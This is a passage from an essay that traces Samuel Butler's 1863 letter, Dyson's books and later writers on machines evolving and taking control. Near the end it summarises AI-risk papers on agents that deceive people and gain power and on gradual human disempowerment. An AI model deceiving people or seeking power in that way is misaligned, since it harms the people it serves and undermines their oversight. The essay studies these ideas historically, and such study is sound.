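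Some programs do evolve in the stricter sense. Dyson's book also covers Tierra, a habitat for self-reproducing programs that the ecologist Thomas Ray was building across a network of computers. In her review for Times Higher Education, Margulis retold the book's story of Dyson watching a tape of Ray's digital organisms with his five-year-old daughter, Lauren. He told her that they were only imaginary, but she insisted that they were not, and Margulis agreed with Lauren. Lauren had a point, because the programs do copy themselves. But like Barricelli's numbers, they do so in a space built for the purpose, and nobody had bred a spreadsheet or an operating system that way.

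### Luck or cunning

Margulis also sided with Butler on the role of chance in evolution. In her account, Darwin held that selection acting on small random variations explains all evolutionary change, and that only human inventions develop by cunning. Butler thought that living things draw on what their ancestors learned and direct their own evolution, just as they direct the making of nests and tools. Margulis valued Dyson's book partly because it treats bodies and machines as products of one continuous process.

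Dyson's reasons came largely from Barricelli, who had concluded that mutation and selection alone could not explain what he saw. Barricelli described a species as a "collective intelligence mechanism" that uses inheritance and crossing to solve problems quickly. He answered the objection that dying or failing to breed takes no intelligence by noting that a single neuron needs none to do its job, yet nobody concludes from this that the brain's owner is unintelligent.

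Margulis oversimplifies Darwin, who left some room for Lamarckian inheritance and whose theory includes selection, which does not work by chance. Barricelli's experiments also do not settle the matter in Butler's favour, because the organisms improved even though nothing in the 512 cells remembered or wanted anything. The experiments show that combining existing parts can be a better source of useful novelty than changing parts one at a time.

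The comparison with the brain is a good reply to the objection that a system cannot be intelligent if its parts are not, but it leaves open what "intelligent" means. If it means only able to solve problems, then evolution is intelligent, and a Darwinian could agree without changing their views. Butler meant memory, design and will, and Dyson never showed that evolution has those.

### The mad correspondent and the World Wide Web

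Dyson credited Butler with foreseeing the evolution of a phenomenon "somewhere between mechanism and organism", which had since appeared as the World Wide Web. The supporting passage comes from the Lunaticus letter, which Butler may not have written. It imagines a time when people everywhere can perceive whatever they wish in any other place, "without any loss of time" and "at a low rate of charge". A sheep farmer could hear his wool sold in London, or sit by the Rakaia River and taste an ice from the Italian opera house. Its author called this the "grand annihilation of time and place" and thought the telegraph had already achieved a small part of it.

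The letter is an impressive forecast of what people would do with cheap, instant communication. A farmer can now follow a distant auction, bid in it and listen to a concert afterwards, although the prediction about the ice has not come true. But all of this extends the telegraph, and live sound and direct dealing with a buyer fit the telephone as well as the Web. The passage does not mention stored pages, links between them or machines that calculate.

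Another line Margulis quotes comes closer to Dyson's idea of something half alive. In it, the author speaks for the machines and reveals their plan to exploit people's enthusiasm until man should "find himself enslaved unawares". The line retells Cellarius's warning as a joke about a conspiracy, but it does not describe a network becoming an organism, an idea Dyson added himself.

### What Dyson warned of

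The best-known lines of *Darwin Among the Machines* describe a game between human beings, nature and machines. Dyson put himself "firmly on the side of nature" and added, "But nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines." Nature here means evolution, which favours whatever spreads, human or not.

Dyson also thought that people might fail to recognise the intelligence that emerged. Tal Cohen, who reviewed *Darwin among the Machines* on his website in 1998, quoted a passage about the brass head, a talking machine of medieval legend. When it speaks, Dyson wrote, "there is no guarantee" that people will understand its language. It might also think on too large a scale, or too quickly or slowly, for anyone to notice. This possibility makes the claim very hard to test, because if the internet shows no sign of a mind, it could have none or people could be looking for the wrong signs.

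Some readers gave Dyson a more definite theory than he had offered. In his introduction to the 1997 excerpt, John Brockman says Dyson views the Web as an "electronic, sentient being". Dyson's text describes code that spreads, combines and gains influence over people's lives. Code could do this without feeling anything, and the text never calls the Web sentient. Cohen took the main claim to be that a conscious mind will inevitably evolve from present technology. Mateosian, however, wrote that Dyson "makes no predictions" and was unsure whether the book had an identifiable thesis. Dyson partly invited the confusion; he told Salon, "You can only sort of hint at things."

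Dyson was clearer about the danger to human ability. At Wake Forest he said people should worry less about machines becoming more intelligent than about people becoming less so. He thought people learn most of their intelligence from their culture, and that it could quickly start to waste away if life became too easy. He often pointed out that babies have more neurons than adults, because people lose the unnecessary ones as they grow up. He also drew an example from his own trade. People had passed down the design of kayaks for ten thousand years, and he was repairing boats partly to keep that knowledge from dying out.

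Butler's second Erewhonian author had a similar fear, that human bodies would shrink once machines did their work. Dyson's version is more plausible because a skill can disappear in one generation if nobody teaches it, whereas bodies would take many generations to change.

Salon's reviewer thought Dyson had replaced Butler's slavery with partnership, since the network cannot exist without people. Dyson described an unequal partnership. He compared people to single-celled organisms when multicellular life appeared, which he called "the end of freedom" for them. A cell in a body is fed and protected, but it can no longer live independently. Dyson said whether this was good or bad depended entirely on one's point of view. Cellarius had promised people much the same comforts under the machines.

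### Wild AI and analog control

Dyson once searched for machine intelligence in the evolution of digital code, but by 2019 he had changed his mind about where to look. In *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, a talk to a group of scientists and writers that August, Dyson (2019) said he was not interested in the "domesticated AI" that companies were trying to sell. He wanted to study AI that evolves in the wild, and he expected it to be analog.

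A digital computer works through strings of separate symbols, one instruction after another. Analog computing, as Dyson used the term, works with continuous quantities, such as how often one signal occurs relative to another. He argued that brains control bodies in this way, and that much of the most interesting computing on the internet had come to work this way too, without anyone organising it. An analog control system has no program in which an engineer could "change a bit here and get a different outcome", so people who look for the program in charge are fooling themselves.

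Dyson supported the distinction with an analogy from mathematics. The whole numbers are infinite but can be listed in order, while the points on a line cannot. He compared digital computers to the whole numbers and living things to the line. Any piece of a line contains infinitely many points, so he thought even the smallest analog system had "the full power of the continuum".

The computer designer Danny Hillis asked Dyson whether he was making too much of the difference between analog and digital. "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it," Dyson answered. Hillis said that the two methods were different engineering tricks for coping with noise, and that either could represent a quantity to any precision. Although half a line may have as many points as the whole, halving an analog signal doubles the noise relative to the signal. The physicist Seth Lloyd added that Claude Shannon had settled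 the question in the 1940s. Shannon's mathematics of communication shows that a continuous signal with noise and limited power and bandwidth carries only a finite number of bits.

These replies defeat the argument from infinity, because every real device has noise. They weaken the point about control much less. Hillis himself distinguished whether a machine's signals are continuous from whether its algorithm sits in a separate program or is built into its structure. Dyson's point about control requires only that the algorithm be built into the structure. Modern neural networks run on digital chips, yet their behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and an engineer usually cannot find one line of code to change. Dyson was right that a machine can lack a readable program, but such a machine does not have to be analog.

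Dyson made a related argument in an essay of the same year, excerpted in Long Now's *Essays by George Church and George Dyson from John Brockman's New Book*. His "third law" holds that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently. Dyson argued that people can build something without understanding it, so the law does not put intelligent machines out of reach, though some people find comfort in thinking it does. He concluded that provably good AI "is a myth" and that people's relationship with true AI would always rest on faith.

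The reply about building is correct, but the conclusion goes too far. Engineers can sometimes prove a limited fact about a system they do not fully understand, such as that a program cannot write outside its assigned memory. Proving that a system will always behave well is much harder, partly because there is no agreed, exact definition of behaving well. At the 2019 meeting, the art historian Caroline Jones asked whether Dyson's faith meant trusting AI to be kind. He said it did not. He believed, without needing proof, that the AI he described existed, and he was more suspicious of it than Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had warned against handing control to corporations.

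Before *Analogia*, Dyson told Danaylov that nobody could completely govern the digital universe, which would always be "a wildness, not a bureaucracy or a national park". *Analogia*, subtitled *The Emergence of Technology Beyond Programmable Control*, gives this view a history. According to Falk in *Tech Support*, the book opens in 1716 with Leibniz urging Peter the Great to send an expedition across Siberia, found an academy of sciences and start work on what would now be called a digital computer.

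Chivers found the book "compelling and oddly beautiful" but could not see how its history of analog and digital technology led to its ending. Dyson concludes that the machines people call servers "have become our masters", which Chivers thought "overly pat". The pun treats dependence as obedience, as Butler did. People rely heavily on servers, but companies own them and decide what most of them do.

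## Whether Butler stands at the head of a line of thought

Dyson also claimed that a line of thinkers foresaw the computer age before anyone could build a computer, and that Butler gave them the idea that machines evolve. A bookseller's description of *Darwin among the Machines*, not Dyson himself, calls this line a "singular scientific and literary tradition".

Butler is not at the head of the whole line. As Mateosian noted in his review of *Darwin among the Machines*, the book starts two centuries earlier with Hobbes, who believed that people, together with their institutions and machines, form an intelligence of a higher order. Hobbes could not explain how such an intelligence would evolve, and Dyson turned to Butler for that part of the story. Dyson also thought the world had neglected many of his thinkers, and he told the Wake Forest audience that things people had ignored thirty or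 three hundred years ago were worth another look.

The claim therefore depends on whether Butler had the idea before anyone else, whether later thinkers got it from him, and whether people had forgotten him by 1997.

### Before 1863

The idea that machines might reproduce is older than Butler. Paley had imagined a watch that could make other watches. *Babbage Meets Darwin* also quotes *Coningsby* (1844), a novel by the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli. Its narrator, describing industrial Manchester, asks why a machine that breathes, moves and has a voice should not be called alive. He finds "machines making machines" still more mysterious and says the sight fills the mind with "curious, and even awful, speculation", but he does not say what that speculation is.

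Asa Gray came much closer in July 1860, in a review of *On the Origin of Species* for *The Atlantic*. He described a man giving an old boat a new rig or rudder. "If boats could engender", Gray wrote, they would pass on such changes, as cattle do. People would keep the best boats for each purpose, the first simple boat would give rise to skiffs and sloops, and the forms in between would die out. Gray's example included variation, inheritance, selection and extinction, three years before Butler wrote about clocks and watches. But Gray used boats to explain species and did not suggest that boats could really breed. Butler reversed the comparison and asked what evolution would do to machines.

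The fear of artificial successors is older too. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein stops making a companion for his creature because their children might threaten the existence of the human species. He acts on the fear, as Butler wanted everybody to do. But Victor worries that the creatures would multiply, not that they would improve from one generation to the next.

Butler's letter combined these ideas in a prediction that machines would succeed people, and added an argument about dependence and a call to destroy every machine. The journalist Benj Edwards wrote in an Ars Technica article, excerpted in Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, that the letter might be the first published argument for halting technology to prevent machines from dominating humanity. The Luddites had smashed textile machinery half a century earlier, but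 they did it to protect their livelihoods rather than humanity as a whole.

Any claim that Butler was first has to be provisional. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) begin their survey of Victorian writing on evolving machines with him, but they had searched mainly in English. Taylor also keeps finding works he had missed. He had never heard of the novelist W. Grove until 2024, when he came across a passing mention in a commentary on a French short story (Taylor, 2026, *When Victorian Locomotives Came to Life*). An earlier writer with the same argument may still turn up in some other newspaper. For now, Butler has a good claim to have been the first to make the whole argument, though not to have been the first to make most of its parts.

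### Readers and lookalikes

The best evidence of Butler's influence concerns Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for BBC radio, Turing said people should expect machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*". He had also listed the Book of the Machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. His mother remembered that he was especially fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens, and she thought it might have started him thinking about building an intelligent machine. One of his closest friends, P. N. Furbank, published a book on Butler in 1948, the year he met Turing.

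Turing certainly read Butler, but he had different reasons for expecting machines to take control. He imagined a machine that learns from a schoolmaster, who rewards and punishes it with two keys standing for pleasure and pain. The machine keeps a record of everything it has done and looks up what worked in similar situations. Once this method had started, Turing thought, machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said nothing about rival owners or people growing dependent on machines. Butler gave him a vivid picture of the outcome, and perhaps an early interest in the subject, but not this argument.

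E. M. Forster acknowledged his debt to Butler in the essay "A Book That Influenced Me". He admired him for "muddling up the actual and the impossible" until readers could not tell them apart. In Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people rely on one vast machine for everything and die when it breaks down, much as they do in the professor's thought experiment in *Erewhon*.

It is harder to tell whether George Eliot drew on Butler. In "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator expects machines to supply, repair and reproduce themselves. He expects them to put labourers out of work first and the most gifted thinkers later, while human bodies grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous". Butler believed she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. His friend Eliza Savage may have given him the idea in a letter of September 1879.

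*Babbage Meets Darwin* gives good reasons to think Eliot could have written her chapter without Butler's influence. She had read *On the Origin of Species* within days of its publication and knew both Darwin and the evolutionary philosopher Herbert Spencer. Her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing about whether animals are machines. Her chapter also differs from Butler's on an important point. The Erewhonian professor argues that machines may become conscious, whereas Eliot's narrator imagines unconscious machines replacing people because consciousness is a useless burden.

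She probably did know about *Erewhon*, however. Her title alludes to *The Coming Race* (1871), a novel by her friend Bulwer-Lytton, and many people took *Erewhon*, which was published anonymously, for its sequel. Sales fell by 90 per cent when Butler was revealed as the author. The critic Marc Redfield has wondered whether Eliot was copying Butler on purpose, as a joke, because some people suspected him of copying Bulwer-Lytton. The idea is ingenious but impossible to prove. A knowing allusion seems more likely than plagiarism, and her narrator explains such ideas by saying that they "seem to be flying around in the air with other germs".

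There is less evidence that Butler influenced Frank Herbert, whose *Dune* novels refer to an ancient war against thinking machines called the Butlerian Jihad. The name fits, and so does the war, since the Erewhonians fought one too. But Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* says only that the letter "is thought to have inspired" it, and Edwards wrote "possibly". Johnson, Sivertson and colleagues (2025) are more confident. In the introduction to *Butlerian Jihad*, a podcast episode from the Boston radio station WBUR, they present Butler's text of 1872 as part of the inspiration for the television series *Dune: Prophecy*. Settling the matter would take Herbert's own testimony, not just a suggestive name.

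Other writers had similar ideas with no known influence from Butler. Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, described a learning machine in "Ye Machine", a paper he read to a discussion club in Cambridge in about 1867. When two of its wheels turned at the same time, the machine would join them with a loose band, which would tighten with each repetition. The machine would thereby come to associate one thing with another. Such machines might build others like themselves, with slight accidental differences, and the ones best at finding fuel would keep going longest. Marshall wrote that natural selection "would thus be in full operation".

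This is more Darwinian than anything in Butler's letter, because nobody chooses which machines survive. Marshall could have seen "The Mechanical Creation", which had appeared in London two years earlier, but *Babbage Meets Darwin* traces his ideas to Spencer, Babbage and the psychologist Alexander Bain. Few people could have learned of evolving machines from Marshall, since his paper was not published until 1994.

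W. Grove's two novels are closer to Butler in spirit. In *A Mexican Mystery* (1888), an inventor builds a locomotive that needs no driver and gathers its own fuel and water. It begins to recognise danger and to resist anyone who interferes with it. In *The Wreck of a World* (1890), set in 1948, locomotives at a works in Dakota learn to make more of their kind. Later generations leave the rails, cross the land and take to the sea, while civilisation collapses. Taylor notes that Butler raised the possibility first but does not claim that Grove had read him.

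The connection between Butler and Barricelli matters more to Dyson's story than any of these, because Barricelli's self-reproducing numbers connect Victorian speculation to von Neumann's computer. Dyson wrote that Barricelli's pronouncements had a "Butler-ish" air and that Barricelli had reintroduced Butler's discredited idea of intelligence at the level of a species, but he did not say that Barricelli had read Butler. By Dyson's account, Barricelli was extending Merezhkovsky's theory of symbiogenesis, which had nothing to do with *Erewhon*.

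Butler does have a place in the history of computing, but through Turing rather than Barricelli. The documented line of influence is short. After Darwin published, several other people seem to have worked out similar ideas independently, and they had little effect on one another. In 1910 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald argued in a supplement to *Scientific American* that machines and organisms both evolve towards a more efficient use of energy. His article was almost completely ignored, even though he was a Nobel laureate. *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports only one later reference to it, an objection in a Theosophist newsletter that machines, unlike animals, need people to select them consciously.

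### Whether Dyson rediscovered him

Butler's work was never really lost. Henry Festing Jones reprinted the 1863 letter in 1912 in *The Note-Books of Samuel Butler*, which came out in London and New York. He added a preface explaining how the letter led to *Erewhon*, according to an editor's note in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*. That collection of Butler's early writings, available online from NZETC, also reprinted the letter. In the 1920s a London publisher issued Butler's collected works, the edition from which Dyson quoted *Unconscious Memory*.

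*The Press* printed the letter again on 5 December 1935, under the heading *Darwin among the Machines*. It called the letter the most notable of Butler's contributions to the paper but did not reproduce it very carefully. The digitised text lacks the passage people now quote most, in which Butler says "we are ourselves creating our own successors". It also reverses the meaning of one of his sentences. Butler had said it was impossible to refrain from asking where the progress of machines would end, but in the 1935 version he promises to refrain.

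Scholars also kept reading Butler. Lewis Mumford discussed the letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), his attack on a civilisation organised around machines. George Basalla examined Butler's comparisons between machines and organisms in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). Bruce Mazlish covered the machine essays in *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), a history of the idea that humans and machines evolve together, published four years before Dyson's book. Some people still find the letter through these earlier books. One of them, who wrote the web page *Darwin among the Machines*, found it through Mumford and thought it the earliest text he knew in which people are developing their own evolutionary successors.

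Dyson's contribution was to place Butler, a Victorian satirist, in a detailed history of computing, whose index, he proudly noted, lists 86 mathematicians. Mumford and Mazlish wrote about machines in general. Turing had already connected Butler to computing, but only in a single sentence, and Dyson built a book on that connection. Dyson may have rescued Barricelli from obscurity, but not Butler. He said Barricelli's work at Princeton had been buried for forty years until he found the papers.

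The book also reached people who would never have opened an edition of Butler's notebooks. Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and its effects on people and blogs at Rough Type, had known the letter mainly through Dyson. When he found the full text, it struck him as a "strange and remarkable piece of work". Margulis said in Times Higher Education that she had no particular interest in the history of technology, and that she found the book so enlightening because of the quarrel between Butler and Darwin. These are only two readers, but Carr passed the letter on to his own readers.

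### The letter as a prophecy of AI

More recent admirers often leave Dyson out. Maria Popova's 2022 essay *Darwin among the Machines*, on her site The Marginalian, treats Butler's letter as a prophecy of artificial intelligence and does not mention Dyson. She even connects Butler's remarks about "feeding" the machines to social media feeds. Her conclusion that Butler "appears to have been right on every count" is far too generous, since he expected machines free of every vice to rule over contented human pets. She also writes that the Erewhonians banned all mechanical devices, although they kept those more than 271 years old.

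The letter spread again in January 2025, after Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, shared it on social media. Edwards then wrote his article, Slashdot excerpted it, and WBUR released its podcast the same month. IFLScience's *In 1863 Samuel Butler Predicted AI Would Rise And Rule Over Humanity* praised Butler's "unnerving accuracy". That accuracy would be hard to measure, since Butler gave no date more precise than "in the course of ages" and did not explain how a machine would think.

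Some of this coverage presents Butler as more earnest than he was. Edwards wrote that Butler "later came to publicly embrace his position". Butler did acknowledge the letter as his, but he disowned the theory to Darwin and in his preface to *Erewhon*. Edwards also said the letter suggested that machines could evolve consciousness. One Slashdot reader disagreed, noting that Butler described beings with no ambition, jealousy or guilt. Butler does give the machines "minds" in the letter, but the argument about consciousness comes from *Erewhon*.

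Butler and Dyson now sometimes appear together in discussions of AI. *The Book of Machines*, a series on the internet forum LessWrong, borrows the title of Butler's treatise and takes from Dyson the idea of a digital universe that imposes its own logic on the physical world, then turns to *Erewhon*. In October 2026, Taylor announced new editions of Grove's novels and recommended them to readers worried about technology escaping human control.

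Two recent papers on AI risk resemble Butler's argument more closely than most of the articles that praise him. In one of them, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI agents that take over human work, deceive people and gain power. Butler also thought competition would force people to keep improving machines, but he expected machines to become rulers by being useful, whereas Hendrycks expected selection to favour selfish behaviour in the AIs themselves. Hendrycks could also discuss software agents that already acted on instructions, while Butler had only the steam engine and its governor.

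*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes people losing influence without a sudden revolt by machines. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and this need will shrink as AI takes over the work. Cellarius's promise of kind machines depended on a similar need for people, and Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens once that need ends.

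These similarities don't show that either paper derives from Butler. Marshall reached the ideas of self-reproducing machines and natural selection through Spencer and Babbage within four years of Butler's letter, and anyone writing in the 2020s had far more to draw on, including modern machines.
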